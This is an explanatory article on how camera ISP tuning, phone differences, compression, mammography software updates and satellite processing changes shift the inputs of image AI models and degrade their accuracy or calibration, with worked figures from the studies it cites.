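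Sharpening exaggerates edges. The usual method, unsharp masking, subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original to isolate the fine detail, then adds a multiple of that detail back to the original. At a boundary between pixel values of 100 and 160, the blurred values might be 115 and 145. Adding the full difference back gives 85 and 175, so the step grows from 60 units to 90, with a thin halo on either side. The early layers of most image networks respond strongly to such steps.

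Finally, JPEG compression splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, using larger steps for the fine ones. Rounding to multiples of 10 changes a fine pattern's strength from 14 to 10, while rounding to multiples of 30 removes the pattern. Lower quality settings use larger steps, so they remove faint detail and can leave visible joins between the blocks.

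### Why engineers tune for people, and do it again for each product

*Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection* (Molloy, Deegan and colleagues, 2023) recounts that carmakers first fitted cameras to give drivers a view around the car, and only later used the images for automatic detection. An ISP often has tens to hundreds of adjustable parameters, so two experts tuning the same camera are very unlikely to choose the same settings.

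Manufacturers usually keep the algorithms inside a hardware ISP secret. According to *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), experts traditionally tune an ISP by adjusting a limited set of controls, then judge the results by eye and with image-quality scores on a small set of images. Neither check measures how well a detector works on the images.

Engineers have to retune the ISP for each product because many of its settings are specific to one lens or sensor. The correction for dark corners depends on the lens, while the black level and colour matrix depend on the sensor. ISP algorithms also differ between manufacturers. *Perceiving Better Moments* (2026), a paper on improving phone photos, reports that phone ISPs vary so much that companies commonly train a separate enhancement model for each device.

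Tuning an ISP for human viewers also helps neural networks. As Diamond and colleagues point out, ISPs turn the output of very different cameras into one familiar kind of picture, and most large training datasets consist of such pictures. This is why a tuned ISP reduced the loss so much in the Arm experiment with two sensors. However, *POS-ISP* (2026) reports that object detectors did worse on the finished images from commercial cameras than on the raw images they were made from.

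### Fourteen detectors, one car park

Molloy and colleagues measured the effect of retuning by processing the same raw photographs in different ways. They photographed cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a car park with three cameras, one of them on a moving vehicle, and labelled 8,156 objects in 580 images. An expert tuned an open-source software ISP by eye for each type of camera. The researchers then changed one of eight ISP blocks at a time, reprocessed the photographs and ran 14 object detectors on the resulting images. The raw files and the detectors stayed the same, so any change in the scores came from the ISP.

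The detectors were all trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled everyday photographs. With the default ISP, they scored between about 10% and 50% on a strict version of mean average precision (mAP) that also rewards accurate bounding boxes.

None of the eight blocks caused a sharp drop close to its default setting, and scores fell gradually as the settings moved further away. Averaged over the detectors, Molloy and colleagues rank the blocks from most to least harmful as follows:

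1. contrast
2. edge enhancement (sharpening)
3. denoising
4. gamma (the tone curve)
5. hue
6. saturation
7. local tone mapping
8. demosaicing

This ranking depends on how far they turned each control, and no common unit exists for comparing a change in contrast with a change in blur. Some of the settings were also far outside anything a manufacturer would ship. They rotated hue by up to 300 degrees, when 180 is enough to turn red into cyan, and raised saturation to four times its normal level. For small departures from the default, contrast, gamma and saturation did the most damage, which is more useful to know when planning a retune. Even so, the gamma change from 1/2.2 to 1/1.8 in the table above is small compared with the tested range of 0.1 to 2, so it would probably reduce these detectors' performance only slightly.

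The size of the loss varied a lot between detectors. Molloy and colleagues calculated how many points each kind of error took off the score. As they increased denoising to its maximum, the loss from missed objects rose from 24.7 to 39.7 points for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, but only from 17.8 to 21 for YOLOv5m, a one-stage detector. Three detectors that shared a ResNet50 network with a feature pyramid deteriorated faster than the others as denoising blurred the images.

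Missed objects are the worst kind of error for a car, and the detectors' confidence scores didn't reveal them. The average confidence of the remaining detections rose as denoising increased. Molloy and colleagues suspect that this happened because the detectors missed the difficult objects, leaving only the easy ones. A team that monitored average confidence after such an update might conclude that the system had improved.

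Detection of small objects worsened first and most. With the default ISP, Faster R-CNN detected them better than YOLOv5m, scoring 16.7% against 13.7%. This lead disappeared when Molloy and colleagues changed the denoising, saturation or contrast far enough. The best detector for distant pedestrians may therefore depend on how the camera is tuned.

All the photographs in the study were taken in the daytime, with the cameras at their least noisy setting. Denoising had little noise to remove, so the experiment shows its drawbacks but hardly any of its benefits. Real retuning also changes several blocks together, and Molloy and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

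A change to the ISP can also help. In *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues (2019) applied sharpening and contrast filters to finished video images before running a pedestrian detector. Depending on the settings, sharpening changed the number of correct detections by −3.2% to +14.4%, and contrast by −10% to +10%. Molloy and colleagues describe earlier work in which Mosleh and colleagues tuned a hardware ISP for a car's object detector and raised its average precision by 30% over manual tuning on 440 test images, so the setting that looks best to an expert is evidently not always best for the detector.

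### The same average with different answers

All these figures are averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. To capture such changes, Cidon and colleagues introduced a measure called instability, the share of pictures for which a model classifies at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other phone's photo incorrectly. In their test, five phones photographed 1,537 pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks on a screen. Curtains kept out daylight, and an app synchronised the screen with the phones.

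A picture counts as stable if every phone's photo of it gets a wrong answer, even if all the wrong answers differ. Cidon and colleagues chose this rule because it is hard to say which of two wrong answers is worse. The rule also makes instability understate how often the model's answer changes.

The 14–17% instability across the five phones reflected differences in sensors and lenses as well as in ISPs. To examine the processing separately, Cidon and colleagues took raw photos from an iPhone and a Samsung and converted each one with both ImageMagick and Adobe Photoshop. The programs stood in for two ISPs because the researchers couldn't access the complete ISP on any phone. They saved the results without compression and ran the same MobileNetV2 on both versions. Accuracy was 54.75% with ImageMagick and 49.96% with Photoshop, and instability was 14.11%.

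From these three numbers we can work out how the answers changed:

| | Photoshop version correct | Photoshop version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ImageMagick version correct** | 45.30% | 9.45% |
| **ImageMagick version wrong** | 4.66% | 40.59% |

The model's answers went from right to wrong on 9.45% of the photos and from wrong to right on 4.66%. The result changed for about one photo in seven, but average accuracy fell by less than 5 points because the gains offset about half of the losses.

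Cidon and colleagues saved raw photos as JPEG files at quality settings of 100, 85 and 50. Accuracy rose slightly as quality fell, from 54.0% to 54.3% to 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photos were unstable across the three settings. With four file formats at their default settings, accuracy varied by 1.3 points and instability was 9.66%. A company that tested an update by average accuracy alone would see no loss from the lower JPEG quality, although individual users could get different answers for the same object.

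Most of the unstable photos were borderline cases, which the model scored low whether it was right or wrong. A noticeable group, however, scored very high on one phone and low on the other. Raising the decision threshold would remove many of the borderline cases but not all of this group.

Cidon and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that differences in image processing explain most of the instability between phones. When they converted raw photos from the iPhone and the Samsung with the same program, instability fell by an average of only 11.5% compared with the phones' own JPEGs. If processing were the main cause, a shared converter should have removed much more. They suggest the phones may already have processed the supposedly raw files. The sensors and lenses also differed.

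Cidon and colleagues also checked whether a phone's processor or operating system could change the model's answer. They ran the model on five other phones using identical stored pictures, and instability was just 0.64%. They traced this to the software that opens JPEG files, which produced slightly different pixels on two of the phones. With PNG files, which store pixels exactly, the instability disappeared. An operating-system update that replaces the JPEG decoder could therefore alter a model's input even if the camera hasn't changed.

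### Larger losses between phones

A model trained on photos from a single type of phone can lose much more. Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, photographed the same pictures on a monitor with nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google. They trained a classifier on the photos from one phone and tested it on those from the other eight. Accuracy fell by 19.4% on average, and the losses were far from symmetrical:

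| Trained on | Tested on | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 2 | Google Pixel 5 | 1.0% |
| Google Pixel 5 | Google Pixel 2 | 5.7% |
| Google Pixel 5 | LG G7 | 20.0% |
| LG G7 | Google Pixel 5 | 32.7% |
| Samsung Galaxy S22 | Samsung Galaxy S9 | 21.9% |
| Samsung Galaxy S9 | Samsung Galaxy S22 | 50.7% |

The smallest and largest losses in the experiment both came from switching to a newer phone by the same maker, so staying with one brand does not guarantee similar images.

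Kim and colleagues then separated the effect of the sensor from that of the processing by training and testing on raw images. The average loss on each phone was between 31.7% and 56.4%, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for processed images. As in the Arm experiment, the ISPs had removed part of the difference between the sensors. But the remaining differences in processing could still greatly reduce accuracy. With a software ISP, leaving out white balance at the test stage lowered accuracy by 56.0%, and leaving out the tone curve lowered it by 49.2%.

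These losses are larger than the gradual decline in the car park, partly because Kim and colleagues removed whole steps, while Molloy and colleagues mostly adjusted them. The training data probably also contributed. The car park detectors were trained on COCO, whose photographs come from many cameras, whereas each of Kim and colleagues' classifiers was trained on images processed in only one way. A company that trains its model only on images from its own camera is in a similar position to Kim and colleagues, and should expect a retuned ISP to reduce performance more than it did for the COCO-trained detectors.

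Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare phones in practical tasks:

- *Machine Learning Models for Indoor Positioning Using Bluetooth RSSI and Video Data* describes a network that locates a phone inside a building from its camera images. After training on images from a Google Pixel, it was right 92% of the time on the Pixel and 73% on a Xiaomi Redmi.
- *A convenient method for the accurate identification of Citri Reticulatae Pericarpium* reports on a model that sorts dried tangerine peel, a traditional Chinese medicine, into four classes. Trained on iPhone photos, it scored 56.2% on a Xiaomi and 52.5% on a Vivo. Five labelled photos per class from the new phone raised these scores to 75.4% and 73.2%.
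- *Artificial Intelligence Based Skin Analysis Models for Predicting Visual Grades* tested a model that grades signs of ageing in the face. It gave the exact grade for forehead pigmentation in 58.7% of images from an SLR camera, 55.2% from a tablet and 50.5% from a phone.

All three studies compare whole devices, so they can't show how much of the loss came from the ISP. Image resolution also differed in the skin study.

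Some tasks are less sensitive. *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* covers a program that reads rapid tests such as those for COVID-19. The study compared photos of the same test strips taken with several phones and found no significant effect of the phone for any of three brands of test (p = 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47). This doesn't prove the phones are equivalent, but using the same strips makes the comparison fairer than most. The choice of phone may matter less for this task because a program can often read a strip just by checking for a line.

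### Are newer and larger models less sensitive?

Newer and larger models usually start out more accurate, but they don't always lose less accuracy when the images change. In the car park, the 2023 detector RT-DETR scored about the same as the 2020 model YOLOv5m near the default settings and generally kept more of its score at the extremes. YOLOv8m, also from 2023, did worse than YOLOv5m.

Yuan and colleagues provide some evidence that training a classifier on distorted images helps more than making it larger. Besides prints, they photographed four real objects (scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog) in three kinds of lighting, using 288 combinations of aperture, shutter speed and gain. Averaged over all these settings, a ResNet-50 classifier was right 26.7% of the time and the much larger ResNet-152 33.8%, but a ResNet-50 trained on deliberately distorted images reached 42.9%. Four objects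 make a small test, and exposure, which ISP software often controls, is only one of the things that change when an ISP is replaced or retuned.

Training also mattered more than size for the 47 image encoders that Ramos and colleagues examined. They used photographs from smartphones and other cameras to check which images each encoder placed closest together. With CLIP, a widely used encoder trained on images and captions, 70% of a photo's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera. With a larger encoder trained on labelled images, the figure was 53%, close to chance. Encoders trained without labels on heavily altered copies of images were generally the least affected by differences in processing. Adding such alterations to the training of a CLIP-type model reduced the amount of information about the processing in its output.

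Ramos and colleagues also classified photos by comparing them with labelled examples. When all the examples shared one type of processing and the new photo had another, accuracy usually fell only slightly. It fell much further when examples from the wrong classes shared the new photo's processing and those from the correct class did not. JPEG quality had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. A hospital or factory that mixes images from old and new cameras in one reference collection could cause the larger drop by accident, for example if most pictures of a rare fault come from the old camera.

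In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the simulated image processing for several large models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Exposure had the largest effect, and the models worked well only in a limited range around the default and failed at the extremes. Very flat or very harsh tone curves also caused sharp drops in performance. Reducing the images to three bits per colour, or eight brightness levels, made little difference to these models. Some models that predict future video as well as movements were more sensitive throughout, and did better with warm colours than with cool ones.

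Liu, Zhou and colleagues also compared two generations of one robot model under different lighting, with the image processing fixed. In normal light, the newer PI-0.5 completed 70.9% of simulated tasks and the older PI-0 completed 55.9%. In extremely low light, PI-0.5 fell to 17.3% and PI-0 to 23.6%. On a real robot in low light, PI-0.5 failed every attempt at four tasks with the default ISP, but succeeded in 66.5% of attempts with an ISP trained for the purpose. The robot model was the same in both cases, so the failures came from the images it received.

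General-purpose models that answer questions about images can also be sensitive. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) examines how consistently such models rate street photographs. Sending an identical request twice changed a model's rating by 0.25 points on average. Ratings differed by 0.60 points between a re-encoded image and the same image in a reordered request, and by the same amount between two reordered requests.

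*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) tested nine models on the same images at four JPEG settings that people can barely tell apart. The models' ranking hardly changed on a test of general image understanding, but it changed considerably on one that asks about the depth of marked points in a picture, even for large commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper recommends a fixed JPEG quality for such tests, or preferably lossless files.

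## Software updates that altered images: mammography and satellite cases

In the phone and car park experiments, researchers changed the image processing on purpose. A routine software update can also change the image processing in equipment already in service. In north-east Scotland, an update to breast-screening X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women an AI system would have called back for further tests.

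A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. The UK programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for screening every three years, and staff normally take four images, two of each breast. Software inside the X-ray machine turns the detector's readings into the finished image, much as an ISP does in a camera. Two specialists then read the images, and if they disagree, a third decides.

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran Mia, an AI product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on stored mammograms from 55,916 screening visits in the Aberdeen region between April 2016 and March 2019. Mia gives each set of four images a score from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches the decision threshold. At the time of the visits, specialists had recalled 5.0% of the women, and about one in six of those recalled had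 cancer. Because Mia ran only on past cases, its recommendations affected no patients.

All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, and the researchers knew of no differences between them when the study began. Mia stayed at version 2.0.1 throughout.

### A threshold from other machines

At Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 26,671 women, or 47.7%. It flagged 97.3% of the cancers that screening had found (sensitivity) but cleared only 52.7% of the women without one (specificity).

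Mia ranked the women much better than these recalls suggest. A randomly chosen woman with cancer scored higher than a randomly chosen woman without it about 95% of the time. The main fault was therefore the threshold, which was too low for the scores Mia gave these images.

Kheiron had trained Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, and calibrated it on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, but had not evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. As with the two ProMax machines in the skull X-ray study, the manufacturer's name was a poor predictor of AI performance.

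This problem existed before the software update. De Vries and colleagues do not split the 47.7% by software version, but their other figures set a lower limit on the recall rate under the old version. Of the 55,916 screens, 10,256 came from machines with the new software. Even if Mia recalled all of those women, it must also have recalled 16,415 of the other 45,660, or 36%.

### A second jump, one machine at a time

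The researchers gave Kheiron a sample of local screens with known outcomes, and the company calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rate at this threshold, they saw it rise suddenly on four of the five machines, on different dates.

They found the explanation in the image headers, which showed that the rises coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Medical images normally use the DICOM file format, which stores these headers as text fields alongside the pixels. The fields can include the machine, the date and the software version. Mia bases its score on the pixels of the four images, so the version number itself could not have affected the result.

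With the new threshold, Mia would have recalled between 8.3% and 13.2% of women screened each month on version 1.7 of the software. After the upgrade to version 1.8, it would have recalled between 23.8% and 38.6%.

The timing of the upgrades makes this strong evidence. Unit 4 received version 1.8 around September 2016, and Units 1, 2 and 3 received it around February, March and May 2019. The region therefore ran both versions for more than two years, and in each of those months Mia recalled a much larger share of women screened on Unit 4 than of those screened on the other units combined. When the other units were upgraded, their recall rates rose too.

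A new group of patients or a change in how staff took the X-rays could also raise an AI's recall rate. But a region-wide change in 2016 would have affected all the machines, and a peculiarity of Unit 4 would not have spread to the others in 2019. An increase in cancer is also an unlikely cause, because screening found fewer cancers with the new software (6.4 per 1,000 women) than with the old (8.4 per 1,000).

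The upgrade dates are estimates, and Unit 3's upgrade came after the three-year study period, so its rise appears only in the additional data, which run to March 2020. The fifth unit never received the upgrade and could have served as a comparison, but it was a mobile unit with few screening exams, and the monthly chart omits it. An engineer who installs new software may also adjust the detector on the same visit, which would produce a rise on the same date.

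The most direct test would be to process the same raw exposures with both versions, as Cidon and colleagues did with phone photos and two conversion programs. De Vries and colleagues report no such test. They note that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect the images, but they do not establish which of them raised Mia's scores.

### The specialists carried on as before

Specialists' readings of the same images showed no sign of a change. De Vries and colleagues used the first specialist's readings for comparison, because the second specialist can see the first one's opinion.

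| First specialist | Version 1.7 | Version 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged | 328 of 384 (85.4%) | 58 of 66 (87.9%) |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| Women recalled | 5.5% | 4.9% |

The recall rates in the last row are calculated from the counts in the paper. Only 66 cancers were recorded on the new software, so the small rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance. The specialists' monthly recall rate varied more on version 1.8 (2.5% to 7.9%) than before (3.8% to 6.9%). But the months with the lowest and highest rates on the new software involved only 282 and 164 women, and rates based on so few people tend to vary more.

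A hospital that judged the upgrade by its doctors' results would have concluded that it was harmless, and for the doctors it apparently was.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. Mia would now recommend a recall for a set of images that scores 0.35 if the images came from version 1.7, but not if they came from version 1.8. With the single threshold of 0.2938, it would have recommended a recall in both cases.

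Kheiron set each threshold at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal. Raising a threshold reduces sensitivity and increases specificity. This rule gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. A screening service might prefer a different balance, since a missed cancer is more serious than an unnecessary recall, but healthy women far outnumber those with cancer.

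De Vries and colleagues tested the two thresholds on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used to set them:

| Reader | Cancers flagged | Women recalled | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 of 303 (98.3%) | 21,929 (48.3%) | 1.4 |
| Mia, one threshold per version | 277 of 303 (91.4%) | 5,896 (13.0%) | 4.7 |
| First specialist | 261 of 303 (86.1%) | 2,446 (5.4%) | 10.7 |

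The new thresholds avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 cancers that the preset threshold had caught. Most of the reduction in recalls came from correcting the preset threshold, which was far too low for either version, so the table doesn't isolate the second threshold's contribution.

Mia still recalled more than twice as many women as the first specialist. The UK considers a recall rate below 9% acceptable when two people read each mammogram. De Vries and colleagues therefore agree with Kheiron that Mia works best alongside human readers.

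The comparison of cancers found is also incomplete, because routine screening had detected all 303. Another 138 women were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, after the specialists had cleared them. With the new thresholds, Mia would have recalled 47 of these women, or 34%. Recalling 13% of them at random would have caught about 18.

### Did the upgrade change only the scores?

As in the earlier example with six scans, a new threshold can fully restore Mia's performance only if Mia still ranks the women as well as before. Comparing Mia's sensitivity and specificity on the two software versions would show whether it does. De Vries and colleagues report these figures by version for the first specialist but not for Mia.

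The closest substitute is Unit 4, which ran the new software for almost the whole study. These are Mia's results on each machine with the two new thresholds:

| Unit | Approximate upgrade | Cancers flagged | Women without cancer correctly cleared | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2019 | 88 of 94 (93.6%) | 87.8% | 12.8% |
| 2 | March 2019 | 72 of 78 (92.3%) | 86.2% | 14.5% |
| 3 | May 2019 | 86 of 95 (90.5%) | 88.7% | 11.9% |
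| 4 | September 2016 | 26 of 31 (83.9%) | 87.3% | 12.9% |
| 5 | none | 5 of 5 (100%) | 85.0% | 15.5% |

Unit 4's recall rate is in line with the others, so the higher threshold corrected the excess of recalls. Its sensitivity is the lowest in the table, but Mia missed five cancers on this unit, compared with the two or three it would have missed at the average rate of the other machines. The uncertainty range for Unit 4's sensitivity is 66% to 95%, and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the machines (p = 0.51).

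The way Kheiron set the thresholds also suggests that the upgrade mainly moved Mia's scores. If the upgrade had badly damaged Mia's ranking, sensitivity and specificity would have met at a lower value on version 1.8, perhaps 80% instead of 87%. But specificity on Unit 4 was 87.3%, almost the same as on the machines that mostly ran version 1.7. This evidence is indirect, and Kheiron had only 97 cancers to set the threshold for version 1.8, so a moderate loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

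The table also shows that machines of the same model can differ after recalibration. The differences in recall rate and specificity were statistically significant (p < 0.001). They may come from the machines or from the women screened on them, and the study doesn't separate the two.

### How long a new threshold takes

Recalibration is slow because it needs images from women whose outcomes are known. Screening in the Aberdeen region found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, so collecting images of 97 cancers would take about 12,000 screens, or nearly eight months of screening across the whole region. Confirming that a woman is healthy takes even longer, because her next screening is three years away. For version 1.8, Kheiron had to count any woman without a cancer diagnosis as healthy, even if she had not yet returned for that screening.

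A hospital could set a provisional threshold much sooner by choosing the score that recalls the same share of women as before the update. With 1,000 screens and no diagnoses, it could set a recall rate of 13% to within about 2 percentage points. This works only if the women are similar to those screened before and the update hasn't changed how the scores rank them, which the hospital could confirm only later.

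Mia's customers could not adjust the thresholds themselves, because Kheiron supplies them. De Vries and colleagues suggest that adjustable thresholds would help some centres, but expect many to lack the data or expertise to set them. They propose a national framework with representative data for setting thresholds. They also call for independent checks of whether a threshold works at other sites with the same machine and software version. Their results come from one AI product in one region with a mostly white population.

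### GEMINI paused the updates

In 2023 the same screening service tried Mia on current patients in an evaluation called GEMINI, which De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. Version 3 of Mia analysed the mammograms of 10,889 women between late February and early October. Two specialists read them as usual, without seeing Mia's results. Senior colleagues then reviewed the 1,345 cases in which Mia had recommended a recall and the specialists had not. They recalled 55 women and found 11 additional cancers.

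Because of the earlier finding, the team paused all changes to the X-ray machines' hardware and software during the evaluation. This kept the images consistent for about seven months but could not reverse earlier changes, and the machines were already running version 1.10 when the evaluation began. Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia first, but time and governance constraints prevented this, so the team used thresholds based on the older images from the same region.

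Mia recommended recalling 14.6% of the women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or the new machine software may explain the increase. With this many women, sampling error is only about 0.7 points either way, so it is unlikely to account for the whole increase. However, the rate on individual machines ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% in the earlier study, and Mia had since changed from version 2 to version 3. The increase was far smaller than the one that followed version 1.8.

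The senior readers would have noticed a larger shift because it would have given them more work. They already had to review 12.4% of all cases. If Mia had recalled a third of the women, as it would have in some months on version 1.8, they would have had to review well over twice as many cases.

The evaluation plan published with *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* required a file containing Mia's exact scores and the machine details from the image headers. Hospitals normally receive only the recommendation to recall or not. Without the scores, a hospital can notice that its recall rate has risen, but it can't work out what rate another threshold would give.

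De Vries and colleagues suggest monitoring AI systems after changes to the imaging equipment, possibly with realistic breast phantoms, artificial objects that look like breast tissue on an X-ray. Staff could X-ray the same phantom before and after an update and compare the AI's scores. Because the phantom does not change, any difference beyond the usual variation between exposures would come from the equipment. A jump as large as the one in Aberdeen would also be obvious on a simple monthly chart of recall rates, though statistical alarms can detect smaller changes sooner.

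Other mammography systems have needed new thresholds. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's system on 9,266 current cases at 12 NHS sites and found that the inputs had shifted enough to require recalibration. Differences between the women or between the machines could cause such a shift, so this result does not confirm the effect of a software update. A larger UK trial could provide better evidence. According to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?*, it will test several AI systems on 660,000 women and is planned to start in autumn 2025.

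### An update that people could see

Pausing updates is only a temporary solution, because manufacturers also use them to correct faults. A later update to the same X-ray model introduced a fault. Hologic's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (August 2024) warned hospitals that version 1.12.0 of the Selenia Dimensions software could produce blurry images when used with a program called C-View. C-View creates a flat mammogram from a 3D scan, so that the woman does not need a separate exposure. Hologic had received eight complaints and warned that doctors might miss a cancer.

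This fault affected people directly, and they reported it. After the upgrade to version 1.8, the specialists could read the images as well as before, so they had no reason to complain. The 2024 fault would probably not have affected Mia, because it reads ordinary digital mammograms, and Hologic said the quality of those did not change.

Hologic told hospitals to stop using C-View immediately. Hospitals could then have an engineer disable it or return the machine to version 1.11.1. Reverting took four to eight hours and deleted all data stored on the machine. Hospitals could afterwards reprocess some of the blurry images, but only if they had kept the raw data, so images that existed only in the hospital's archive could not be repaired.

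If a hospital's AI uses a separate threshold for each version of the imaging software, going back to an older version changes the AI's input again. The hospital would need to restore the old threshold for each machine when it reverts that machine's software. Who must check the AI after another company's update is a question for medical device rules.

### Adding 1,000 to every pixel

A software update can also alter images in a simple and fully documented way. The European Space Agency's (ESA) Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth's land surface about every five days in 13 bands of visible and infrared light. Farmers, foresters, disaster agencies and developers of AI models use the images. Each pixel value represents the share of light that the surface reflects, multiplied by 10,000, so a value of 3,000 means 30%.

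On 25 January 2022, ESA began adding 1,000 to the values in all bands so that it could store negative readings from very dark surfaces, such as deep water or shadows. Sensor noise can push these readings slightly below zero, as can an atmospheric correction that subtracts a little too much. The file format cannot store negative numbers, so ESA's software had been replacing them with the lowest allowed value. Readings of −30 and −5 both became 1, and the average over a dark lake came out too high. With the offset, they become 970 and 995, which preserves the difference between them. A camera sensor's black level serves the same purpose.

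Anyone who calculates with the new values must first subtract the 1,000. A common measure of plant cover, the normalised difference vegetation index, shows what happens otherwise. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light (NIR), so the index compares the two:

index = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

A field with a near-infrared value of 3,000 and a red value of 500 has an index of 2,500 / 3,500, or 0.71, which indicates dense vegetation. If the offset of 1,000 is left in, the values are 4,000 and 1,500, and the index is 2,500 / 5,500, or 0.45. The offset cancels out in the subtraction but adds 2,000 to the sum. Someone comparing December 2021 with February 2022 without removing the offset would see a false loss of vegetation.

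The error is largest where the surface is darkest. All three surfaces below have the same true index:

| Surface | NIR | Red | True index | Index with offset left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 6,000 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 500 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Dark, such as a shaded forest | 600 | 100 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

A model trained on images from before 2022 has the same problem if nobody removes the offset.

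Unlike most changes in image processing, this one is almost fully reversible. Subtracting 1,000 restores the old scale. Matching the older images completely also requires replacing negative results with the lowest value the old format allowed, which discards the information ESA wanted to preserve. The negative readings already lost from the older images can't be recovered.

ESA's users also had an advantage over the researchers in Aberdeen, who learned of the X-ray update only when Mia's recommendations led them to search the headers. ESA numbers each version of its processing software and records the number in every image file. Its *Processing Baseline* page lists the versions with their dates and the reasons for each change, and a monthly quality report tracks them. The page lists 11 versions between November 2015 and March 2021 for one of the two main image products. ESA withdrew one of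 these, from June 2016, because the colour bands were misaligned, and replaced it within six days. Another, from November 2018, reduced the noise in very dark images. Such a change also alters a model's input, but users cannot reverse it with a single number.

The X-ray image headers also included the software's version number, but users can tell from it only that the software has changed. To correct a model's input, they also need to know how the change affects the pixels. ESA had published the exact change in pixel values for Sentinel-2.

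### Mixed scales in a training set

Even a documented change can cause errors years later. TerraMesh is a collection of more than 9 million satellite data samples for training general-purpose models of the Earth's surface, including TerraMind. It contains Sentinel-2 images from before and after January 2022. According to the paper that introduced it, its creators removed the offset from the later images.

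*Investigating a Hidden Data Inconsistency in TerraMesh* (2026), a blog post by a user of the collection, reports that the two groups still don't match. The author compared the lowest pixel value in each image across part of the collection. Before the change these values clustered around 0, but from 24 January 2022 they went down to about −1,000. The average values of the later images were also 722 to 966 lower, depending on the band.

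If the creators had forgotten to remove the offset, the later images would have higher values rather than the lower ones they have. The pattern would fit a second subtraction of 1,000 from images that no longer contained the offset, but the post does not establish how the error arose. The images show different places and seasons, which may explain why the gap is not exactly 1,000 in every band. The lowest values change abruptly on a single date, which is stronger evidence than the averages.

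If the values for the field in the earlier example were 1,000 too low, they would be 2,000 and −500. The vegetation index would be 1.67, although no real surface can exceed 1. A person checking the index would spot the mistake at once, but a neural network processes negative values like any others.

Developers usually rescale such data before training by subtracting each band's average and dividing by its standard deviation. TerraMesh supplies these averages and standard deviations, which the author believes were calculated from the mixed images. In the red band, the later images are 938 lower on average, about half the standard deviation of the earlier ones. Rescaling both groups with the same figures leaves this gap in place. The author's remedy is to add 1,000 to the later images, limit all values to between 0 and 10,000, and calculate new averages and standard deviations.

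Nobody has shown that the mismatch harmed a model. The author investigated after noticing regular fluctuations during training and worse results than expected on another set of Sentinel-2 images. Both could have other causes, and the post does not compare models trained with and without the correction. The mixture might reduce accuracy on correctly processed images, as the author suspects. It might also make a model less sensitive to such offsets, because it was trained on the same kinds of landscape on both scales. Training the same model on the original and the corrected collection would show which effect is larger.

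## Replacing a lidar or updating its firmware

Vehicle makers also replace lidars and update their firmware, and both change the point cloud. Many lidar detectors divide the space around the vehicle into small cells or columns and summarise the points in each one. If a new lidar puts fewer points on a pedestrian, some of these cells become empty and others hold fewer points, so the network receives different input values for the same person.

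### How many rows land on a pedestrian

A typical spinning lidar fires beams at a fixed set of vertical angles, and each beam produces one row of points as the device turns. At distance *d*, two beams separated by a small angle *a* land about *d* × *a* apart, with *a* in radians (one degree is 0.01745 radians). Beams separated by 0.43° therefore land about 15 cm apart at 20 m and about 37 cm apart at 50 m. A pedestrian 1.7 m tall gets about 11 rows of points at 20 m and 4 or 5 at 50 m.

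The table below shows the same calculation for other lidars, on the assumption that each lidar's beams are evenly spaced. The Velodyne specifications come from *LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), and those of the AT128 come from its maker, Hesai.

| Lidar | Vertical field | Gap between beams | Rows at 20 m | Rows at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai AT128 | 25.4° | 0.20° | 24 | 10 |
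| Velodyne HDL-64E (64 beams) | 26.9° | 0.43° | 11 | 4–5 |
| Hypothetical lidar with 32 beams | 26.9° | 0.87° | 5–6 | 2 |
| Velodyne 32E (32 beams) | 40° | 1.29° | 4 | 1–2 |
| Velodyne Puck (16 beams) | 30° | 2.00° | 2 | 1 |

Halving the number of lidar beams over the same vertical field of view roughly halves the rows of points on a pedestrian. Velodyne's 32-beam model puts only a third as many rows on the pedestrian as the 64-beam model, because it also spreads its beams over a taller field of view.

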